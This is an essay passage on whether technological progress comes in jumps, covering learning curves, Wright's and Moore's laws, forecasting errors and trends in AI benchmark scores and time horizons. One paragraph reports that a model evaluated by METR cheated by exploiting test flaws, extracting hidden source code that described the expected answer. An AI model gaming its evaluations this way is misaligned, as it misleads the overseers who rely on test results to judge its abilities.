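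Egyptian kings also stopped asking for such large pyramids, and most later ones were much smaller. As with the *Great Eastern*, the record size depended partly on what a few rich customers wanted. The case still shows that fast growth over a century, through five record-breaking pyramids, does not guarantee growth in the next century.

### Computing hardware

Computing is a different kind of exception, because progress was fast but new technologies did not make it much faster. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey and colleagues (2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, a roughly trillionfold gain. During that period, computer makers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, then put many transistors on a single chip.

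The transistor shows that a major invention can leave such a trend almost unchanged. Researchers at Bell Labs demonstrated it in December 1947, when it was too unreliable to replace the tubes in a computer. Makers of hearing aids adopted it in the early 1950s because it was small and used little power. By the time transistors displaced tubes in most new computers, around 1960, they had been improving outside computing for more than a decade. The jet cars similarly took the speed record when they became slightly faster than piston-engine cars. The transistor may have improved very quickly, as Korzekwa would expect, while the record for computing kept improving at its old pace.

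*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) found that the smooth trend began with a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Progress in computing therefore sped up sharply once, and later inventions did not speed it up again. This contradicts the idea that every major advance shortens the doubling time, but not the weaker claim that some do.

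### How selection favors the claim

Technologies usually become famous because they improved, so histories of technology can make fast progress after a first demonstration look more common than it is. In a hypothetical set of 100 first demonstrations, 20 lead to fast progress and 80 to slow progress or none. If histories mention 90% of the fast cases and 10% of the others, a reader will find 18 fast cases and 8 others. Fast progress will seem to follow 69% of first demonstrations rather than the true 20%.

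The marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis measured a bias of this kind in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). Earlier studies had found that the first company in a market usually kept a large share of it, but many of those studies had asked surviving companies whether they were first. Golder and Tellis used accounts written at the time, covering about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and found that almost half of the true pioneers had failed. Later companies often got the credit for being first, as Pampers did for disposable diapers, although Chux was on sale earlier.

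Hindsight can also affect which version of an invention counts as the first. Grove's experiments count as the first fuel cell partly because later engineers made fuel cells work. If a historian skips the early failures and calls the first promising version the "first," the account leaves out the delay and progress seems to begin at once.

Percentages can also make ordinary progress look fast. Suppose an old device performs 100 units of work and a new one performs 1, and engineers add 5 units a year to each. In the first year the new device improves by 500% and the old one by 5%. When progress is linear, the doubling time at any moment is:

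doubling time = current performance ÷ yearly gain

For the new device, this is about ten weeks at first and 20 years by the time it reaches 100 units, where the old device started, even though the pace of engineering hasn't changed.

One remedy is to measure growth only after the new technology matches the old one. The laser and optical fiber still show fast growth by this measure, because they quickly improved on records set by older technologies. The 300-fold rise in American penicillin output would be excluded because it began from almost nothing.

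### A fairer test

For a better test, researchers could take every new device reported in certain journals, patent records or exhibition catalogs in, say, 1900, 1925 and 1950, and follow them all, whether or not they later succeeded. For each device, they would choose a metric, a rival technology and a definition of practical use before looking up what happened next. They would then record its performance after 5, 10, 20 and 50 years, and count abandoned devices as results rather than missing data.

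If 20% of a sample of 200 demonstrations led to fast progress, the margin of error on that share would be about 5.5 percentage points. Failures are hard to find, though, because few people keep measuring a device that nobody uses, and reports from the time leave out inventions that attracted no attention.

No study closely matches this design, but several replace anecdotes with a defined sample. In *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), Golder and Tellis studied 31 categories of household durables in the United States to find when sales took off. They required a larger percentage increase when sales were small, so that a small absolute rise would not count as takeoff. In the 16 categories introduced after the Second World War, takeoff came an average of six years after the product went on sale. By then the price had fallen to 63% of its original level, and 1.7% of the eventual market had bought the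 product.

Energy technologies can take decades to reach widespread use. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied 16 of them from different historical periods. A formative phase is the early period of experiments and small markets that prepares a technology for mass commercialization. Bento and Wilson used several indicators to date the start and end of each phase, and found that the phases lasted 22 years on average. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) measured the time from invention to widespread deployment, which ranged from 20 to almost 70 years.

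These figures don't conflict, because the studies measure the time between different events. A product already on sale has overcome most of the problems that delayed fuel cells. All three samples also consist largely of technologies that reached a market, so they probably understate the typical wait and provide little evidence of how often a demonstration leads to no further progress.

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied the performance, instead of the sales, of 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Performance usually stayed flat for long periods and then rose in irregular steps. It did not follow the single S-curve that many writers on innovation had assumed, in which performance rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology matures.

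Some of those steps are inevitable, since any record stays flat until someone breaks it. The long plateaus matter more, because they make a few years without progress weak evidence that a technology has matured, and a burst of progress weak evidence that the new rate will last.

### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

Rapid improvement seems more likely when trials are cheap and quick, many designs remain untried, somebody wants an imperfect version, and the device does not have to meet a hard physical or safety requirement before its first use. The entries below are rough judgments about the period after each first demonstration.

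| Technology | Cheap, quick trials | Many untried designs | Demand for imperfect versions | No hard requirement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast progress |
| Transistor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast progress |
| Fuel cell | Yes | Yes | Not until spaceflight | Yes | Slow progress for a century |
| Fusion power | No | Yes | Little | No | Slow progress for decades |
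| Supersonic airliner | No | Few | Little | No | No improved successor |
| Pyramid | No | No | Yes, for a time | Yes | A century of growth, then none |
| Atomic bomb | No | Yes | Yes | No | Fast progress |

Fuel cells developed slowly after Grove even though experiments were inexpensive and there was plenty left to try, which suggests that demand matters a great deal. The transistor had a market in hearing aids before it was good enough for computers, but fuel cells had no similar market before spaceflight. Safety requirements can eliminate this kind of early market. For example, airlines may not sell tickets on a plane that lands safely only most of the time, and self-driving cars face a similar obstacle.

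The evidence on cheap trials is mixed. In *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, Wilson (2012) found that energy industries moved to larger units only after experimenting with many smaller ones, often for a long time. This fits the idea that engineers learn most from trials they can afford to repeat. But Bento and Wilson found that unit size did not seem to explain how long the formative phase lasted, perhaps because small units can be cheaper to test and still have to wait for customers.

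Two cases show that the conditions do not always predict how quickly an invention improves. The atomic bomb needed an enormous investment and a critical mass of material, yet it improved quickly because governments were willing to pay for both. Penicillin was cheap to study and doctors badly needed it, but skepticism delayed it for about a decade. Conditions are also easy to fit to cases whose outcomes are already known. A fair test would be to have people score new inventions on all four conditions at the time of the first demonstration, then see which ones improved.

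## Do learning curves explain the fast early gains?

Cheap, repeated trials help a new invention because people improve with practice. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright found that this improvement followed a regular pattern in airplane manufacturing. Each time the total number of airplanes built doubled, the cost of building one fell by about the same percentage. Researchers now call this pattern Wright's law, and a graph of it an experience curve or learning curve.

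Wright's law predicts rapid improvement soon after a product's introduction, as Korzekwa claimed. But it explains only part of the fast early progress in the histories of technology, because some of that progress came before production began.

### Wright's law

The law is usually written as:

c = a·x^(−b)

Here *c* is the cost of one more unit, *x* is cumulative output (the total number of units made so far), *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is called the learning rate. For a learning rate of 20%, *b* is about 0.32.

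Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20%. The second unit costs $800 and the fourth $640. Going from 1 unit to 1,024 takes ten doublings, which cut the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original $1,000. The next 1,024 units are only one more doubling, which cuts the cost by another 20%, from $107 to $86. The manufacturer would have to make about a million units to repeat the first, roughly tenfold reduction.

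A new product can therefore improve much faster than an established one even if its engineers are no better at learning. If a company has made a million of an old device and makes 50,000 more this year, cumulative output rises by 5% and the device's cost falls by 1.6%. If it has made 1,000 of a new device and makes another 1,000, the new device's cost falls by 20%.

The 20% learning rate comes from early studies. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) thought it almost certainly resulted from biased samples. In their own data on 51 technologies, the exponents imply learning rates of about 5% for wind turbines, 23% for solar panels and 44% for transistors.

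### From units to years

Wright's law describes improvement per unit made, while Korzekwa's claim is about improvement per year. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how many units are made each year.

If a factory makes the same number of units *q* every year, its cumulative output after *t* years is *qt*, and the cost is a·(qt)^(−b). Differentiating this gives the rate at which cost is falling, as a fraction of its current level:

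yearly rate of improvement = b ÷ t

If output is constant and each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 20%, cost is falling at a rate of 32% a year at the end of the first year, 3.2% a year at the end of the tenth and about 1% a year at the end of the thirtieth. The decline slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, without any change in the workers or the product.

Most successful products sell in growing numbers, however. If yearly output is q·e^(gt), growing at a rate *g*, then cumulative output starting from zero is (q ÷ g)·(e^(gt) − 1), and the result is:

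yearly rate of improvement = b·g ÷ (1 − e^(−gt))

When *t* is small, the denominator is close to *gt*, so the rate is again about *b* ÷ *t*. As *t* grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the rate settles at *b*·*g*. The table compares constant output with output that doubles every two years, for which *g* is about 0.35.

| Years since production began | Constant output | Output doubling every two years |
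|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% a year | 38% a year |
| 5 | 6.4% a year | 14% a year |
| 10 | 3.2% a year | 12% a year |
| 20 | 1.6% a year | 11% a year |

When output is growing, the fast early gains end after about seven years, when the rate of improvement is within a tenth of its final value. The technology then improves by a steady percentage each year, which can still be much faster than an older technology improves. If output of the older product grows by only 3% a year, the same learning rate improves it by about 1% a year.

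These formulas can help check whether learning from production could have caused a given burst of progress. Korzekwa doubted that experience curves could explain accelerations lasting decades, such as the one after steamships were introduced, and suggested counting ships or voyages to find out. Steam crossing speeds doubled in about 50 years. If speed followed a curve with the same exponent, rising by 25% with each doubling of cumulative voyages, then cumulative voyages would have had to double about three times in that period, growing by a little over 4% a year. That seems possible for a growing industry.

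Transatlantic freight prices show some evidence of a learning curve. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) found that, after the first steamship crossing, the cost of shipping wheat and cotton from the United States to Britain fell by 15.5% with each doubling of cumulative trade. The fit was loose, though, and freight prices do not measure speed.

By contrast, learning from production can't have been the main cause of the laser's early gains. Even on the slower estimate, light intensity doubled every six months for 15 years, or 30 times. If intensity had risen 25% with each doubling of cumulative output, this would have required about 93 doublings of output, from one laser in 1960 to roughly 10^28 by 1975. Even if intensity had doubled with each doubling of output, the world would have needed about a billion lasers by 1975, years before the compact disc created a mass market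 for them.

### How Wright's law turns into Moore's law

Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. The trend later slowed from a doubling every year to one every two years, according to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*. Researchers who study technology costs use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

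c = c₀·e^(−mt)

Here c₀ is the cost at the start and *m* is the yearly rate of decline. Wright's law attributes progress to production, whereas Moore's law mentions only time, so they look like rival theories. In 1979 Devendra Sahal, whose work on technologies such as tractors influenced Korzekwa, showed that they often make the same prediction. If cumulative output grows exponentially, *x* is x₀·e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes:

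c = a·x₀^(−b)·e^(−bgt)

This is Moore's law with *m* equal to b·g, the same steady rate that the table approaches.

If costs fall exponentially at rate m for some reason unrelated to production, and output happens to grow exponentially at rate g, a graph of cost against cumulative output will still show a learning curve, with *b* equal to m ÷ g. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the logarithm of solar panel prices fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative output rose by 0.318 a year. The ratio is 0.38, which matches their direct estimate of *b*. A good fit to Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that making more solar panels made them cheaper.

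### How accurate are the forecasts?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. The formula that combined the two did worst. It fitted past data well but made large forecasting errors, as formulas with too many adjustable parameters typically do.

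Another of the six laws related cost to annual output instead of cumulative output, which would be right if savings came only from operating on a larger scale. Its short-range forecasts were slightly worse than those of the other laws. Nagy and colleagues concluded that learning and economies of scale probably both matter.

Lafond and colleagues then compared Wright's and Moore's laws more closely. They assumed that future output was known, which gave Wright's law an advantage that real forecasters don't have. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's. When one law overestimated a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

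This is because cumulative output is very smooth. A bad year for sales barely affects a total built up over decades. By their formula, if production grows by about 10% a year, with typical fluctuations of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates by only about 2 points. Cumulative production therefore adds little information beyond the date.

The size of forecast errors matters more for the question of jumps. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs were clearly falling. They modeled each cost as a random walk with drift:

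log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs are falling. The noise is a random shock of typical size *K*. In a random walk, each shock permanently changes the level but not the drift. After an unusually good year, the forecast therefore continues from the new level at the old rate, whereas with a fitted trend line, costs would tend to return to the old path.

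Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of data. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, is approximately:

K²·(τ + τ² ÷ m)

The first term comes from shocks that add up over time, and the second from the difficulty of estimating the drift from a short record. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this model predicted, because shocks tend to persist from one year to the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this persistence, the model matched the errors well.

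For solar panels, they estimated a drift of about −0.10 and a *K* of about 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. Their full formula implies that the price after ten years should be about 37% of the starting price, with roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 18% and 76%. The typical error over a decade equals about seven years of progress, so a technology can end up far from its forecast without a jump in any particular year.

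Forecasts do not seem to err mostly in one direction. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than predicted in their longest-range forecasts, where they had the least data. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Meng and colleagues compared expert and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies in 2021 and found that both tended to underestimate how far costs would fall.

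### What the errors imply about jumps

Dividing the typical yearly shock *K* by the yearly drift expresses ordinary fluctuations in years of progress, the same unit used for jumps. The table shows the results for five of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical yearly shock, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 1.0 |
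| Transistors | 39% | 0.5 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 1.5 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | 1.2 |
| Aluminum | 2% | about 4 |

For solar panels, a ten-year jump would be almost seven times the typical shock, which would practically never happen if shocks follow a normal distribution. For aluminum, it would be only about two and a half times the typical shock, so ordinary price movements should produce one every couple of centuries. This supports AI Impacts' decision to judge separately whether each jump was robust.

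The normal distribution is an assumption, and it would fail if a few shocks were huge and most were small. Farmer and Lafond looked for such extremes in their forecast errors and found little evidence of them. They saw cost trends change in several cases, but not often enough or by enough to make forecasting useless.

However, the data can't rule out rare, very large jumps. The 53 series contain only about 950 yearly changes in total. The average trend in AI Impacts' collection had about one large robust jump per thousand years, and at that rate one would expect only about one jump across all 53 series. These series are also unusually likely to be smooth, because most come from earlier studies of experience curves and each follows the average cost of a single product already on the market. They are good evidence that the price of an established product rarely jumps, but they provide little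 evidence about what happens when a different product replaces it.

### Improvement before production

Learning curves usually start with commercial production, so they miss improvements made between the first demonstration and the first sales. Researchers made optical fiber far clearer before commercial systems appeared, and the record temperature for superconductors rose fastest before anyone sold wire made from the new materials.

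*Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while nobody was producing them commercially. It attributed the gains to research and development that created new materials, changed how devices were made, and made their features smaller.

A version of Wright's law that uses the number of experiments instead of units sold might explain the fast early gains, but it is hard to test. Researchers presumably learn from each experiment, and may well learn the most from the early ones. However, laboratories rarely publish how many experiments they run, and one experiment can be far more informative than another.

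Missing data on early output can also make the learning rate look too low. Suppose a company has already made 1,000 units when the published figures begin. An analyst who starts counting from zero will see ten doublings between the first recorded unit and the 1,024th, when cumulative output has only about doubled. If the cost falls by 20% over that period, the analyst will calculate a learning rate of about 2% instead of about 20%. Lafond and colleagues corrected for this by estimating past output from its later growth rate. The correction has a large effect on the results for products whose output grows slowly, and they acknowledged that it was mostly untested. It helps explain why they obtained an implausible learning rate of more than 80% for milk.

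### Does production cause the cost to fall?

Even after sales begin, it is unclear how much of the fall in cost is due to production. Lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs can raise output instead of resulting from it. For example, a graph of cost against output for wartime penicillin would look like a learning curve, although output grew partly because researchers had found better molds and better ways to grow them.

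Another possibility is that production lowers costs indirectly. Growing sales lead companies to expect a larger market, which makes R&D more worthwhile. In that case, a government might lower a new product's cost by buying a lot of it, but only if companies expected the demand to last.

The best way to test Wright's law against Moore's law would be to look at a sudden change in output. Nagy and colleagues note that if solar production began to grow faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict that cost kept falling at the same rate. Their database did not contain enough such cases to decide between the two. A forecaster can use either law over a few years of steady growth, but the difference is crucial to anyone deciding whether to pay for more production.

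Costs can also rise while output grows. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced the costs of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. Construction costs per unit of capacity fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990, partly because new plants needed pollution controls. The later plants were cleaner, so the rise was not simply a failure to learn, but a cost curve records only the higher cost.

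Coal power also shows a limit that learning can't remove. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency rose to more than 30% over the first 80 years, then stayed about the same for the next half century. The price of coal showed no long-term downward trend, so McNerney and colleagues concluded that it sets a floor on the cost of coal-fired electricity. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the total cost. If the other 60% followed a 20% learning curve for ten doublings, the total would fall only to about 46% of its original level, compared with 11% if all costs followed the curve.

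### Other reasons for a fast start

If production can't explain the earliest gains, one likely cause, which Korzekwa suggested, is that first versions have many faults that are easy to fix. For example, if a device has ten separate faults that each halve its performance, and engineers fix one every six months, its performance doubles every six months for five years, rising about a thousandfold, and then stops improving. During those five years, the trend looks like steady exponential growth, and no one could tell from it that the faults were running out. The record temperature for superconductors may have followed a similar path.

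A demonstration also settles arguments about what is possible. According to Korzekwa, few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected Maiman's design to work. Suppose six teams of equal size are each pursuing a different design, and only one is any good. If the other five teams switch to that design once it works, the effort devoted to it rises sixfold without any new money. This effect should be smaller when experts already agree on the design. The teams competing to fly across the Atlantic, for example, seem to have had no major disagreement about how to do it.

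New funding also often follows a first demonstration, as it did for wartime penicillin. But a demonstration can slow progress if people conclude that the technology will never be reliable, as investors did after the first Atlantic telegraph cable failed.

Rivals can speed up progress too, since they do not have to repeat all the inventor's mistakes. Digitopoly's *Spillovers, Bottlenecks, and More Invention After Invention* (2025) describes how businesses learn at little or no cost by watching and imitating one another. Its example is viral marketing, a cheap way for early internet companies to win customers. Secrecy and patents can limit this learning, but competitors can at least learn from a successful demonstration that a solution exists.

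These causes are hard to separate from learning by doing once a product is on sale. A factory may improve because its workers gain experience, because a laboratory supplies a better material, or because a rival has found a better process, and the same cost curve can include the effects of all three. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* proposes tracing individual innovations in solar power back to R&D, learning by doing or economies of scale. This takes much more work than fitting a line to cost data, but it could show why costs fell.

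R&D seems to explain the gains right after a first demonstration better than learning from production does, because there is usually little or no production at that stage. Learning from production can become the main cause later. This change may not be visible in the performance data, so a forecaster who sees a smooth trend should still ask whether its original cause is running out.

### Smooth curves and sudden replacements

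The overall record can jump even when each technology improves gradually, because a new technology can take the record from an old one. The record jumps if something keeps the new technology from competing until it is already much better, as the width of the Atlantic did for aircraft.

A learning curve for a whole industry can hide such replacements. Terzi and Nicoli studied more than 4,400 rocket launches and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. The cost fell by about 21% with each doubling of the cumulative payload, close to the traditional figure for Wright's law.

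But very little of this came from getting better at building the same rockets. Before 1995, the whole decline came from moving payloads to cheaper families of rockets, while costs within families rose. After 1995, costs within families fell too, but switching still contributed more. Within a family, each doubling of payload cut the cost by only about 6%.

Whether a replacement looks sudden also depends on whether we measure the record or the average. Suppose a new rocket costs one-fifth as much per kilogram as every existing rocket. The record for the cheapest launch falls by 80% on its first commercial flight. The average cost falls steadily over several years as the new rocket carries more of the payload. It has fallen by 8% when the new rocket carries a tenth of all payload, and by 60% when it carries three-quarters, roughly the share that the American company SpaceX now has.

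Terzi and Nicoli found a change in the trend in 2010, when SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket, parts of which it later reused. They also tested their method by fitting it to data up to 2015 and forecasting the next ten years. When they used the long-run growth in payload, the forecasts stayed within the margin of error through 2023, but the method tended to underestimate how far costs would fall. A curve fitted to older rockets could not fully account for how quickly customers would move to a cheaper rocket.

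Customers can experience a jump even when the technology has improved gradually. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* cites an estimate that early sewing machines cut the time to make a man's shirt from 14 hours to 75 minutes. From a quick look at the history, the researchers got the impression that the machines had improved slowly and that people bought them once they became worth the price. A household that bought one would have gone from hand sewing to a machine more than ten times as fast, without using the slower machines in between.

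## Has AI progress come in jumps?

AI Impacts looked for jumps in AI as well as in older technologies. In the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, it found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It also found none that large from AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012 and convinced many researchers that neural networks were worth pursuing.

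Only two contests preceded AlexNet's, too few to establish a reliable pace of progress. In 2010, the first year of the contest, the winning program failed to identify the main object in 28.2% of images, even with five guesses for each. The winner's error rate was 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet's was 16.4% the next year. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, AlexNet's improvement would have taken 3.9 years, so it came about 2.9 years early. But if the true pace had been 0.8 points a year, AlexNet would have been almost 11 years early.

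### One scale for many benchmarks

Researchers usually measure AI with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks. A new benchmark is often too hard for every model but too easy for the best ones a year or two later. Its scores can therefore rise abruptly even when the models improve steadily, and they stop rising once the models get nearly everything right.

To follow progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks. Several of them work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They assumed that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty:

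score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 would score 93%. A later model with the same gain in capability over GPT-5 would score 99.9%, so the first gain would add 76 points to the score and the second only 7.

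Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1 and measured everything else relative to it.

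The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 units a year, along a roughly straight line. To make this figure easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The two metrics were closely related:

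time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours. It also means that time horizon grows exponentially when capability grows linearly. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

A single number hides some differences. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Averaging over many benchmarks could also hide a jump in one skill.

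Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a change in the growth rate. In simulated data, it could detect a doubling of the rate within about two to three months. By then, the best model would be only 0.09 to 0.14 units ahead of the old trend. The upper figure is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and its predecessor o3. Detection would be this quick only if real data were about as clean as the simulated data.

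### Faster growth since 2024

Epoch publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before, an increase of about 90%.

More recent figures are similar. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026), Epoch puts the pace at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a further acceleration.

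The usual explanation for the faster growth is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Companies train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1-preview, in September 2024. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe large gains in mathematics and science during 2025 that came largely without bigger training runs. However, Epoch dates the change of pace to five months before o1-preview, so either that date is imprecise or something else was already speeding up progress.

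Time horizons also grew faster. The table's estimates come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the doubling times follow from the release dates.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
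| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2 months |

None of these steps is close to a ten-year jump. At the doubling time of about seven months that METR originally found, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 145,000. For a metric that grows this fast, it is more realistic to look for jumps of a few months or a year.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt reported that he had seen no very large jumps. He had thought an 8-hour horizon was plausible by then, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. Instead, the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025.

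The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the pace at about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can easily multiply a small part of its budget by ten, but it can't keep doing so once that part makes up most of the budget.

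The most recent doubling times are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had and too few remained to show where it would fail. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. The model could therefore represent a jump of a full year's progress, or it could be slightly worse than GPT-5.2. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artifact.

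Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), the estimate depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

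### A single step or a faster pace?

METR released an update on November 20, 2026, after adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, fairly summarizes the difficulty. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

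The models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so time horizons may mostly describe progress on such tasks. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

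Two weeks earlier, METR had published a separate study of Anthropic, based on access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on a benchmark index the company uses. METR attributed most of the speedup, with great uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

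Data from publicly available models could instead show a single step up at Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, with the pace otherwise unchanged. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered this a valid reading of the public data, though he had always doubted it. He argued that a lasting acceleration is the better explanation once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. AI Impacts has a similar rule of waiting for a second surprising data point before treating a faster pace as the new trend.

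A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts a company 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend, which would be a small jump even if all the extra progress had come in one step. The size of the change is also in doubt. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

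### Two measures of the same skill

A test of research skill shows how much the choice of metric can matter. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures "experimental research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or improving an existing model. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second AI model writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The second model is always the same, so the test does not reward coding skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions, and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They then tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026, giving each model six attempts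 at each task.

They scored the results in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares only the final scores, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the expert's result.

| Measure | Doubling time from 2023 to December 2025 | Doubling time since December 2025 |
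|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Performance multiplier | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

The growth rate changed greatly on the first measure but not at all on the second. Over nine months, efficiency that doubles every 3.0 months grows eightfold, while a final score that doubles every 14.6 months rises by about half.

Diminishing returns could explain much of this difference. Suppose that each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a researcher's score. An expert who finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours would have been at 0.9 after 20 hours and 0.8 after 10. A model that is always 0.1 ahead of the expert reaches 1.0 in 20 hours, for a compute multiplier of 2. A model that is 0.3 ahead needs only 5 hours, for a multiplier of 8, but its final score is just 30% higher than the expert's. In this example:

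doubling time of the compute multiplier = 0.1 ÷ monthly gain in final score

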